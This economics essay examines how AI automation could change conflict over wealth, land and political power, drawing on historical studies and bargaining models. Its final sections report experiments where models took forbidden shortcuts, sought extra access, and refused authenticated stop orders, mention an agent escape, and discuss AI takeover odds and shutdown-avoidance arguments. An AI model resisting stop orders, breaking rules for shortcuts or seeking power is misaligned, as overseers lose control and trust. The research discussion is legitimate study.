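Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of labour's economic importance. They argue that real power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being necessary for production. A society could try to spread this ability widely enough that everyone has a say in its laws, but not so widely that anyone could bring it down. They compare this to people going to the gym once physical work no longer kept them fit.

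The analogy leaves out an advantage of strikes over sabotage. Railway workers can restart the trains after a strike, and the strike fails if few of them join, whereas one person acting alone can commit sabotage that does lasting damage. If many people could cause great harm, a government would also have a strong reason to watch all of them. Trammell and Patel do not describe an arrangement that avoids these problems.

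Dividing control of military AI looks more practical than spreading weapons more widely. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that these systems follow the law, and that no single person be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. The systems would then refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers can now. This safeguard would work only if people other than the ruler could check what the systems do, and a powerful ruler might remove it before attempting a coup.

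### Who would own the machines

Control of the state would matter more if private wealth became extremely concentrated. Trammell and Patel measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As an example, they say the coefficient for income might settle at 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

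Inequality could keep rising because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Today a shortage of workers holds down the return on extra machines, but machines that need no workers would remove this limit. Suppose one family has ten times as much wealth as another and earns 12 percent a year while the other earns 10. If both reinvest everything, the richer family will have about 25 times as much wealth as the other after 50 years.

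Large investors can earn higher returns than small ones, partly because they can invest in private companies. These companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep growing, because outsiders find it hard to value companies whose worth depends on secret technology. AI might reverse the trend by making private companies easier to value or by pooling small investors' savings.

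How fast investors' wealth grows also depends on how much risk they take. Suppose a yearly bet either triples the stake or loses it, with equal chances. Someone who stakes all their wealth each year will almost certainly be ruined within ten years. Someone who stakes half will typically end up where they started, because a win doubles their wealth and a loss halves it. Staking a quarter gives the fastest typical growth, about 6 percent a year, while staking a twentieth gives about 2 percent. The Kelly rule is the formula for finding the stake that makes wealth grow fastest. Trammell and Patel argue that, over a long enough period, nearly everything would belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, invested roughly by this rule and bound their heirs to do the same.

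A democratic government could interrupt this process with taxes. Trammell and Patel think high taxes would be easier to justify under full automation, since nobody would need a reward for working hard, and many people already consider inherited wealth less fair than wages. The 62.5 percent tax in the example might then be possible. But investors could move their capital abroad more easily than they can now, because factories would no longer have to be near skilled workers.

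Fast growth lets investors shift their capital away from a high-tax country sooner. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes. If all new investment goes to the other country, the investor can have twice as much capital there as in the first in about a decade at a 5 percent return, and within a year at a 100 percent return. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might also grow powerful enough to ignore pressure from the others. Trammell and Patel therefore favour an international agreement on taxing capital, but do not think it would be easy to reach.

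### When money buys policy

Great wealth does not automatically bring control of the government. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls on 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with what the government did. After accounting for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference. Other researchers then showed that the middle class and the affluent had agreed on about 90 percent of these proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53 percent of the rest. That is a nearly even split, but there are far fewer affluent people, so each affluent person seems to have much more influence.

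In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political organisation asked congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen group of them that the people attending were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others did. Such meetings give donors a chance to change details of a law that few other people notice, though they don't guarantee votes. Money has less influence when the public is paying close attention. Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars on the 2020 contest for the Democratic presidential nomination and won only American Samoa.

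Under full automation, the owners of capital might be able to influence a government without donations, by threatening to move their machines elsewhere. A government that depended on taxing those machines would have to worry about losing them, as a town with one large employer worries about losing it now. Owners would have the most influence over taxes on capital, which are also a democracy's main way to limit their wealth. Land and power plants are harder to move, so their owners could not make the same threat.

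### Whether a richer society has more to fight over

Growth makes control of the state more valuable, but it also leaves the losers with more. If every amount in the election example rises tenfold, a party that cares about its average number of units makes the same choice as before. Growth changes the choice if people value additional units less as they get richer, or if it changes what the winner can take.

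Democracies have been much more stable in rich countries. By the end of the twentieth century, about 70 had fallen in countries poorer than Argentina was in 1976, and none in richer ones. Thailand in 2006 was probably the first exception. Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, explains the pattern with a model in which people in rich societies have too much at stake to turn against democracy. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset earlier thought that wealth makes losing office easier to bear. SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* quotes his explanation but calls the answers so far "mainly speculative".

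Both explanations depend on what the losers can keep. Let a party's well-being in points be 100 − 1,000/x, where x is its income. Each additional unit of income then adds less well-being than the one before, and well-being stays below 100. Suppose the party in power either gets 70 percent of output and leaves the other party 30 percent, or takes everything except 10 units.

| Well-being gained by holding power instead of losing it | Output of 100 | Output of 1,000 |
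|---|---|---|
| The loser keeps 30% of output | 19 points | 1.9 points |
| The loser keeps only 10 units | 89 points | 99 points |

If the deaths and fear in a struggle take 5 points from each side, a party sure of winning would still fight in the poorer society when the loser keeps 30 percent, but not in the richer one. If the loser keeps only 10 units, however, growth gives both sides slightly more reason to fight. Oil wealth has sometimes had that effect in civil wars.

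A party that cares only about its share of output, or about ruling for its own sake, gains as much from power in a richer society as in a poorer one. People can tolerate an opponent in office for four years if they expect another election, but an army that needs no human soldiers might let that opponent stay for good. If either side expected this to become possible soon, it would have a reason to seize control first, however rich both sides already were.

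## What earlier growth did to conflict over resources

For most of history, rulers fought over land at least as often as over who should govern. The evidence on whether economic growth reduces such fighting is mixed. Europeans seem to have fought less where a new crop made food cheaper, and countries conquer far less territory now than they did in the nineteenth century. But industrial growth helped a few countries conquer much of the world, and rising oil income brought more violence in Colombia.

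### When land was the limit

In a farming economy, a group could gain much by taking its neighbours' land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that land had a weight of 0.54 in English production before 1760. At that weight, a group that doubled its land per worker would raise its wages by 45 percent. At a weight of 0.05, the gain would be 3.5 percent. Better farming methods did not remove this incentive for long, because the population tended to grow until each person had little more than before.

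*The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900* (Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) describes how ordinary such wars were. In many places nobles had a legal right to wage private war, and peasants owned weapons too. Fighting usually stopped for the winter and resumed in spring.

In thinly populated regions, such as much of Southeast Asia before colonial rule, rulers often raided their neighbours more for captives than for land, because they had plenty of land and too few people to farm it.

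### The potato and European wars

European farmers began growing potatoes as a field crop in the late 1600s. An acre of potatoes yields far more calories than an acre of wheat or barley, so the same land could permanently feed more people. Iyigun and colleagues used this change to test whether higher productivity reduces conflict.

Cheaper food could also, in theory, increase conflict, because it makes armies cheaper to feed. Soldiers in the war of 1778–79 between Prussia and Austria dug up so many potatoes that people called it the Potato War. But higher wages give people more reason to stay at home, and land becomes less worth fighting over if food prices fall far enough. People buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper. If a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 percent, farmers can sell 10 percent more food only if the price falls by about 17 percent. They then earn about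 9 percent less from the same land.

Iyigun and colleagues divided Europe, North Africa and the Near East into 274 squares, each 400 kilometres wide, and counted the battles in each square in every half-century from 1401 to 1900. They compared how the number of battles changed after 1700 in squares with good and poorer climates for potatoes. They used climate rather than harvests because war affected what farmers planted. They also adjusted for how well each square suited older crops such as wheat and rye.

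After 1700, a square that was one standard deviation more suitable for potatoes had 1.74 fewer battles per half-century than it would otherwise have had. This effect is large, since the average square had 1.79 battles, though counts ranged from 0 to 105. The estimate remained negative when Iyigun and colleagues adjusted for rivers, mountains and distance from the coast, and when they left out the Napoleonic Wars. Fewer conflicts broke out, but those that did were not clearly shorter. The effect was no stronger in very cold years, so potatoes probably did not reduce conflict mainly by protecting people from bad winters.

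The timing of the decline is less convincing. Taken alone, none of the four half-centuries after 1700 differs clearly from 1401–1450. More than half of the estimated drop comes from unusually high violence before 1700 in areas suited to potatoes, especially in 1551–1600 and 1651–1700, so some of the decline could be a return to normal. The effect of potatoes is also hard to separate from that of other crops, because potatoes and wheat suit nearly the same places.

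Even if the estimate is right, Europe did not become peaceful. Excluding colonial and naval battles, the study's sources list 323 battles in the fifteenth century and 694 in the nineteenth. Part of this increase may come from better records. The potato seems to have kept the number of battles lower than it would have been, but other changes pushed it up.

### Whether it pays to conquer an industrial economy

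Land's share of income fell during the Industrial Revolution, which made farmland less worth seizing. In *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986), the political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued that countries can get what they need by seizing territory or by trading, and that industry has made trade the better choice. The best examples are Japan and West Germany, which both lost a lot of territory in 1945 and then became far richer than they had been before the war.

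Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that modern economies depend on skills and finance, which are harder to seize than fields or mines. The paper found that, among pairs of countries after the Second World War, economic development and open financial markets were associated with fewer military disputes. It also found that development makes it easier for countries to fight far from home, so developed countries may fight less over territory but more over other countries' policies.

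In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman disputed the claim that industrial economies are hard for conquerors to exploit. He examined several occupations, including Nazi Germany's rule over western Europe. By later estimates, France's payments to Germany came to more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942 and about half in 1943. Liberman argued that industrial societies can be easier to exploit than farming ones because they produce more beyond what people need to survive, and because an occupier can control their food supplies, railways and telephones. He also argued that if the occupier is ruthless enough to suppress resistance, most people keep working because they need their wages.

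An occupier can gain even if the occupation does a lot of damage. Suppose a region produces 100 units a year, which falls to 70 under occupation. If the occupier takes 40 percent of the remaining output and spends 8 units on its garrison, it gains 20 units a year, while the inhabitants lose 58. The struggle is negative-sum, but a conquest that cost 200 units would still pay for itself in ten years. The occupier may not be able to stay that long, however. Germany held most of France for only four years, and its conquests united much of the world against it.

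### How much territory countries conquer

Despite Liberman's evidence, conquest has become much rarer. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro calculated in *The Internationalists* (2017) that countries conquered about 295,000 square kilometres a year between 1816 and 1928, and about 15,000 a year after 1948. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had almost disappeared, but governments still seized small pieces of land, often hoping to avoid a war.

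Industrial growth alone cannot explain this decline, because the countries that industrialised first kept conquering territory at a very high rate for another century. Hathaway and Shapiro attribute much of the decline to the 1928 treaty that outlawed war and the resulting refusal to recognise conquests. Nuclear weapons and American alliances also made conquest riskier after 1945. These changes all came within about twenty years of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

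Russia's war against Ukraine shows that large conquests can still happen between industrial economies that trade with each other. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and declared four more Ukrainian regions annexed in 2022. By the end of 2025 it occupied about a fifth of Ukraine, or roughly 120,000 square kilometres, as much land as countries conquered in eight average years after 1948. Economic gain was probably not the main motive, and the fighting destroyed much of the industry Russia could have gained, including the large steelworks in Mariupol. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh by force in 2020 and 2023, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Other governments already regarded the region as part of Azerbaijan, so legally this was not a conquest of foreign territory.

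### Colonial conquest

People outside the first industrial countries often lost land because of industrial growth. British mills needed cotton, which does not grow in Britain. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture, well over half the area of England and Wales. In the 1830s, the US government forced tens of thousands of Cherokee, Creek, Choctaw and other Native Americans out of the Southeast. Planters then forced enslaved people to grow cotton on much of the land, largely for British mills.

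Later inventions made other places more valuable to colonisers. Demand for rubber soared in the 1890s as air-filled bicycle tyres spread. In the Congo, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium took hostages and killed villagers to force people to collect wild rubber. Growth had made a forest plant worth fighting over, and radio later did the same for the airwaves.

Industry also made conquest easier for industrialized countries. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 people in a morning and lost about 50 of its own. By a common estimate, Europeans and their descendants overseas controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914.

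In the potato study, Iyigun and colleagues exclude colonial and naval battles from their estimates, so their results do not show whether countries with more food fought more overseas. The study's sources list 4 such battles in the fifteenth century and 719 in the nineteenth, slightly more than half of all the battles they list for that century.

### Coffee, oil and violence in Colombia

Higher income can reduce violence by raising wages, because people then give up more when they join an armed group. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect. Higher income can also increase violence by giving armed groups more to steal, which Dube and Vargas Duque (2013), in *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*, call the rapacity effect. They expected the opportunity cost effect to be stronger when the price of a crop like coffee rises, because growing it takes a lot of labour, and the rapacity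 effect to be stronger when the price of oil rises, because producing it takes very little.

In an early draft of the article, Dube and Vargas (2008) explain this with a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. In the model, people can work or join a group that steals from workers and owners of capital. They keep joining until a fighter gets no more than a worker has left after the theft.

Suppose 100 people each choose to work or fight. Each worker earns 1, and owners of capital receive 100 in all. Fighters steal a share of all income equal to 2 percent times the square root of their number, so 16 fighters steal 8 percent. The other 84 people work, which makes total income 184. Each fighter gets 0.92, the same amount each worker keeps after the theft, so nobody gains by switching.

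| | Wage | Income of capital owners | Fighters out of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 100 | 16 |
| Coffee boom | 2 | 100 | 9 |
| Oil boom | 1 | 200 | 36 |
| Both incomes double | 2 | 200 | 16 |
| Owners' income triples | 1 | 300 | 64 |

The number of fighters depends on the size of the prize relative to wages, as does entry into a Tullock contest. If the prize and wages both double, the number of fighters stays the same.

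Since the 1960s, Colombia had been in a civil war between the government, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries, who often worked with the army. Both the guerrillas and the paramilitaries recruited poor rural workers, and former members of one guerrilla group reported earning a salary. In oil regions, paramilitaries drilled into pipelines and sold the oil. They also took public money, and the mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets.

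The data cover over 21,000 violent events in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 and come from newspapers and from reports by Catholic priests in remote areas. Dube and Vargas Duque compared how violence changed in places that produced more or less of each good as its world price moved. No Colombian village controls the world price, so this comparison largely avoids mistaking violence's effect on the economy for the reverse.

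A later draft, by Dube and Vargas (2009), gives the size of these effects:

| | Coffee, 1997–2003 | Oil, 1998–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price | Fell by about half | Rose almost fourfold |
| Wages | About 12% lower for farm workers in the average coffee municipality | No clear effect |
| Local government revenue | No clear effect | 5% higher where companies produced oil, 23% higher along pipelines |
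| Guerrilla attacks | 4% more | No clear effect |
| Paramilitary attacks | 6% more | 13% more where companies produced oil, 27% more along pipelines |
| Deaths and injuries | 6% more | No clear effect |

These changes are relative to places that did not produce the good. Dube and Vargas estimate that the fall in coffee prices led to about 495 additional deaths. They suggest that both sides became more active in coffee regions because both could recruit there. In the oil regions, they suggest, a mayor was unlikely to pay off two rival groups at once, and the paramilitaries may have won the competition for payments because of their ties to the army.

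Dube and Vargas also considered other explanations. Coffee farmers might have switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, but satellite images show no greater increase in coca where coffee was important. Government attacks did not fall in either case, so the army had not simply withdrawn. The pattern was similar for other goods, with violence rising when prices fell for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and when prices rose for coal and gold.

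The results are good evidence that the source of income matters, but they do not show that oil booms or low wages start civil wars, because Colombia already had armed groups and a government that was weak in many regions. Comparing municipalities can also exaggerate the national effect if fighters move between them. The coffee effects were modest, given that the price fell by half.

Later research complicates the result for farming. Nelson (2023) studied two Colombian rebel groups separately and found that coffee income affected violence only by the stronger one. *Agricultural Windfalls and the Seasonality of Political Violence in Africa* (2022) links harvest income to violence, particularly in heavily farmed areas and after good years, and suggests that militias with ties to political elites may be responsible. Crops can therefore be worth fighting over too, at least after harvest. Across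 countries, falling farm prices tend to bring on civil wars, but changes in oil and mineral prices have no clear effect.

AI-driven growth would resemble an oil boom if most of the income went to owners of machines. In the extreme scenario for the United States in 2030, owners' income rises by about 80 percent relative to workers' pay, close to the doubling in the example's oil row. The United States has much stronger courts and police than rural Colombia had, so a rise in armed robbery is not the most likely result. People could instead compete harder for public money through lobbying or corruption. In poorer countries with active militias, a highly automated mine or data centre might attract violence as the pipelines did.

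A universal income would not fully replace the effect of wages in reducing violence, because a coffee picker who joins a militia loses their wage but would keep a payment made whether or not they fight. The payment could still reduce violence by making people less desperate, or by giving them something the government could take away if they joined.

### Who sees the world as zero-sum

People can also fight because they believe others' gains must come at their expense, even when this is not true. In the 1960s, the anthropologist George Foster argued that villagers in rural Mexico had an "image of limited good". They saw land, wealth and even respect as fixed in amount, so they thought a neighbour who got ahead must have taken something from everyone else. This view could be reasonable in a village with little land and hardly any growth.

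In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 US residents whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense, for example between rich and poor or between citizens and non-citizens. They combined the answers into an index of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.51. People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, but also stricter limits on immigration, so zero-sum thinking is not confined to one political party.

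Respondents also placed their own household, and those of their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents, on a five-step income scale from far below to far above average. Each step a family had risen since the great-grandparents' time was associated with a score about 0.02 lower, so a family that rose from the bottom to the top would score about 0.09 lower, or two fifths of a standard deviation. The association was about equally strong for each generation's rise. Families that had moved down did not have clearly higher scores.

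Other family experiences fit the same pattern. Immigrants scored about 0.04 lower on zero-sum thinking than other respondents with similar characteristics, and their children about 0.03 lower. Black Americans scored higher than any other group, and those with enslaved ancestors scored higher still. Slavery enriched some people at others' expense, so a family's history can accurately teach zero-sum thinking.

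Growth also seems to matter, but less than one might expect. Chinoy and colleagues used a survey of many countries to compare people who grew up during faster or slower growth. They estimate that someone whose country's economy grew by 5 percent per person each year until they turned 20 would score only about 0.02 lower than someone who grew up with no growth. All these results are correlations, and families may differ in other ways that also affect their beliefs.

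Upward mobility is also limited as a way to change people's beliefs, because the survey measures it by how families rank against each other, and growth cannot move every family up the ranking. More movement in both directions might still reduce zero-sum thinking, since families that rise score lower on it and families that fall do not score clearly higher. But if wealth comes mostly from machines and the richest families earn the highest returns, fewer people may move up even while everybody's income grows.

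### What would be different with AI

The potato may have made land less worth fighting over by helping farmers grow more food on each acre, and AI could do the same. But cheap food would do little to lower the price of land if the owners of machines wanted it for factories and solar farms.

The higher wages that discouraged fighting in Colombia could disappear under full automation. Wages might not matter to armies anyway if machines did the fighting. A government that used a machine as a weapon would still give up what the machine could have earned elsewhere, but it would no longer have to persuade anyone to leave a well-paid job and risk their life.

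Automation would also change what an occupier could take. Skilled workers can flee or work badly on purpose, but an automated factory would have no workers, so an occupier wouldn't need Liberman's methods of controlling a population there. But the owners could delete the software before the invaders arrived, and advanced chip factories depend on parts and maintenance from other countries. A solar farm or a mine would be easier to keep running, so natural resources might again become more attractive to conquer than advanced industry.

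Trade would remain a good alternative to conquest as long as countries needed each other's products. Today even the countries with the most advanced AI depend on foreign suppliers, such as ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. If automated factories could produce almost anything from local sunlight and common minerals, countries would lose less trade by going to war. They would also need their neighbours' resources less, at least until their own ran short.

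The most worrying parallel is with colonial conquest, because AI-driven growth would probably begin in some countries before others. Britain's income per person grew by roughly 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century, multiplying by about 2.7 over a hundred years. If one country grew by 20 percent a year while the others grew by 3 percent, its income relative to theirs would multiply by that much in less than seven years. The Sudanese at Omdurman had nothing to protect them against a much stronger attacker. Nuclear weapons now give some countries that protection, but most countries don't have them.

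People would also have little time to adjust their beliefs and institutions. The potato spread over more than a century, and how Americans think is still linked to what their families experienced three generations ago. At 20 percent annual growth, an economy would be 38 times larger by the time a newborn turned 20, while most voters and leaders would have grown up when growth was slower.

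## What AI agents and people would both want

Slow-changing beliefs would matter less if AI agents and people wanted different things, since two parties struggle over a resource only if both want it. An AI agent doesn't need a waterfront house or a place at a famous university. But machines run on chips and electricity, and factories and power plants take up land, so an agent with a large project could use much of the compute, energy and land that people also want. It might also want influence over the government, which can tax machines or switch them off.

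### Agents that work for somebody

Most AI agents now act for an owner or a user. If two companies' agents bid for the same warehouse, the conflict is between the companies. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that economists can treat all the agents a company controls as one big agent. Such agents pursue whatever their owners want. A collector's agent will bid for a Rembrandt, and the agent of someone competing for the largest fortune will compete for it too. Making agents more obedient does not settle these conflicts.

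An agent can also end up with a goal that nobody meant to give it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A far more capable agent with an unintended goal like this could enter conflicts on its own behalf.

### How much is enough

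An agent that only has to keep a museum at 20°C needs a heater and some electricity. It might want a spare generator in case of a power cut, but a tenth generator would add almost nothing, so it has little reason to compete for one.

Other goals have no such limit. In the Forethought essay on labour, Trammell imagines someone who wants as much happiness in the world as possible and can turn capital into happy artificial minds. Suppose this person gets 0.1 points from each unit of capital spent on minds, and up to 10 points from personal consumption, by the earlier formula 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ). The first units are worth far more as consumption, but after about 4.6 units, consuming another adds less than 0.1 points. Someone with 1,000 units would therefore consume about 4.6 and spend the rest on new minds.

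This person, whose aim is generous, shows that humans can have unlimited wants too. An AI agent doesn't necessarily have them.

Goals about rank are different again, because growth cannot satisfy two agents that each want more than the other has.

### Why a small share can suit both sides

Suppose people and an AI agent could struggle over 1,000 units of resources, each with an even chance of winning. The winner would get 999 units and the loser would keep 1. People value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase adds one point. For them, 10 units are worth 1 point and 100 are worth 2. The agent values resources linearly, so every unit is worth the same to it.

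| | People's units | People's points | Agent's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggle, on average | 500 | 1.5 | 500 |
| People get a secure 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 900 |
| People get a secure 300 | 300 | 2.5 | 700 |
| Equal division | 500 | 2.7 | 500 |

People prefer any secure amount above about 32 units to the struggle, because losing would hurt them much more than winning everything would help. The agent prefers any division that gives it more than 500 units. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives people between about 32 and 500 units to the struggle. Economists call this set of divisions the bargaining range.

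Growth widens this range. With 10,000 units at stake, people would settle for 100, which is 1 percent of the total instead of 3 percent. The range narrows when the agent is stronger. An agent that would win 99 times out of 100 would give up no more than 11 of the original 1,000 units. These results also assume that the agent keeps to the deal later.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI agents to value additional resources less the more they have, as most people do. In its main example, an agent's satisfaction with w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). The agent has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and it believes there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay it for cooperating. It would cooperate for about 394 dollars. If it were 90 percent sure of being paid, 81 dollars would be enough. An agent that valued every dollar equally and had the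 same chance of success would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe.

The proposal fails if an agent is more confident that it can take over than that it will be paid, and nobody can safely test this by giving an agent a real chance to take over. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models that had learned to be cautious with small sums mostly stayed cautious when the stakes were enormous.

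No such deal is possible if both parties care only about having the larger share. An unequal division leaves one of them behind, and an equal split gives neither what it wants. The damage from fighting wouldn't deter them either, as with A in the opening example. They could at most toss a coin, which would give each the same chance of winning as an evenly matched fight.

Two parties with linear values can both gain if each takes more of the resources it values more, even though splitting any single resource between them is constant-sum. Suppose there are 100 units of land on Earth and 100 in space. People value a unit on Earth at 3 points and one in space at 1, and the agent values them the other way round. If they split both kinds evenly, each side gets 200 points. If people take the Earth and the agent takes space, each gets 300. They could also share the cost of research, since both can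 use the results.

### Whether most goals lead to power

People could rely less on such deals if few agents wanted large amounts of resources. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many would, because things like resources and survival help achieve almost any final goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

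In a simplified version of the argument, an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is best in nine cases out of ten.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state with an inescapable dreamland of 90 harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep. The same reasoning now implies that the agent will choose dreamland ten times out of eleven. A clever agent would hardly change its mind about shutdown for that reason. Counting possible goals is therefore a poor way to predict which goals training will produce.

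Thorstad also points out that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help most people with most of their plans, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Anyone who expects a catastrophe must believe that AI agents will care so little about people that they would take everything from them.

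In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker claim. Tarsney defines an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and how likely it can make them. Gaining new options without losing any can only benefit an agent, so an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to take them. But most real choices open some options and close others. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that likes only a few outcomes will want better chances of reaching those. We often can't predict what an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is.

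In Tarsney's view, the argument is strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. It is much weaker in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky.

One agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza. One friend's power limits another's once they want different toppings and stop giving way. Similarly, people and AI agents would struggle for power only if they wanted different things and didn't give way to each other.

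### What current models do

Experiments in 2026 found that AI models rarely take resources or access they should not. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models look after a Linux computer, with 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge looked for steps that went beyond what a task required, and the researchers corrected its results using human checks. Power-seeking rates ranged from zero to 5.6 percent of tasks across models. The highest rate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly reflects confusion, because the model often started the next task before anyone had assigned it.

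Some models were much less willing to stop work. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a message with the correct security code ordering it to abandon its task, it refused 60 to 70 percent of the time, on the grounds that the message was a trick. Azarm and colleagues count this separately from power-seeking. A careful human administrator might also distrust such a message, but an agent that mistakes real orders for fake ones is hard to control whatever its motive.

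In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested why models take shortcuts. Ten models received tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking another team's budget credits without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose from about 2 percent to 18 percent. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less often if it no longer helped with the task. Stressing that success was critical made no difference.

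These results fit a mild form of instrumental convergence, in which models take resources when that helps them finish a job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. But the results weaken one of Thorstad's reassurances, that language models understand morality and instructions too well to pursue a goal at all costs. In 83 percent of the cases that a review confirmed, the model had opened a document with the rules before it broke them or used the shortcut.

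Both experiments used short tasks, which gave the models little chance to build up resources, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave if it ran a business for a year. Rare behaviour can also matter when agents do millions of tasks. OpenAI paused training in September because one agent escaped.

### Whether a wage would buy food

People could lose out to machines even if no AI agent had goals of its own. Economists often answer this worry with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or cook 1 meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write 10 reports, but the person could write only 1. If the person cooks and trades each meal for 5 reports, the person gets 5 reports an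 hour instead of 1, and the machine's owner gives up 5 reports for a meal instead of 10.

But the person may not earn enough to live on. If an hour of machine time costs 2 dollars and the machine cooks ten meals in that hour, each meal costs 20 cents. Nobody will pay a person who cooks one meal an hour more than 20 cents an hour, or 2 dollars for a ten-hour day. Restrepo's model has the same ceiling on pay.

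Now suppose the land that grows one person's food rents for 1 dollar a day, until solar farms bid the rent up to 5 dollars. Machine time gets more expensive too, because machines need land for their power. But a solar panel captures about a fifth of the sunlight it receives, while crops usually store less than 1 percent, so higher rent adds much less to the cost of machine time than to the cost of food. If machine time rises to 2.50 dollars an hour, the person can earn 2.50 dollars a day, which buys half a day's food. The person and the employer are both still better off trading than not trading. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a 2024 blog post, makes a similar point about energy.

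Something like this happened to horses in the United States, where the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. *What about the horses* acknowledges that they must have kept some comparative advantage over engines. But feeding them took roughly a quarter of American cropland, and most were no longer worth the cost of keeping.

Unlike horses, people can learn to use new machines, and some customers will want a human to serve them. Forethought notes that in the simplest models these machines would raise wages, just as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* estimates about a one in three chance that wages fall below what people need to survive within 20 years, and about two in three within 100. These are one author's guesses, and they depend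 on land and energy becoming the main limits on production.

People can also own things, which horses cannot. In the example, someone who owns the land that grows their food gains from the higher rent. They receive 7.50 dollars a day, 5 from the land and 2.50 from work, and their food costs 5. A tenant with the same job has only the 2.50 and goes hungry, but a transfer of another 2.50 dollars a day would cover their food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise concludes that people may need some income other than wages.

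If total energy use grew to 100 times today's, guaranteeing everyone today's average would take only 1 percent of it. Land is harder to guarantee because farms and pastures cover over a third of the world's total. People would have to grow food on much less land, or keep a share that an agent needing a lot of land would be unlikely to consider small.

### A model in which stronger agents bring no benefit

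Cai and colleagues reach an even bleaker conclusion about trade. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents. Each agent always spends a constant fraction of its money on its own products and a constant fraction on other agents' products, and cares only about its average well-being per round in the very long run.

Suppose there is one dollar in the economy and two agents, A and B. A gets 1 point for each dollar it spends on its own products and b points for each dollar it spends on B's. B spends all its money with A. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with the whole dollar and gets 1 point a round. If A buys only from B, each ends up with half the dollar, and A gets b/2 points a round. A therefore does better buying from B only if B's products are more than twice as good for the money.

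Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents therefore never buy from people, and people who bought from the AI agents would eventually run out of money. In equilibrium, people trade only with each other, and the AI agents bring them no benefit.

The result depends largely on the assumption about value for money. People without customers would normally cut their prices until the AI agents bought something, as the cook in the earlier example could. They can't do that in the model because it fixes how much each buyer gets for a dollar, which rules out comparative advantage. Counting only the long-run average also gives strange results. Someone who spent their savings on a cure for cancer and lived another forty years would have gained nothing by this measure, because the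 money would be gone.

People also can't own or tax the AI agents. Suppose instead that taxes or dividends moved a tenth of the AI agents' money to people every round, and that people got 20 points per dollar from AI products and 1 point per dollar from products made by people. If people spent everything on AI products, they would end up holding one eleventh of the money and get about 1.8 points a round. If they held half the money and traded only among themselves, they would get 0.5 points a round.

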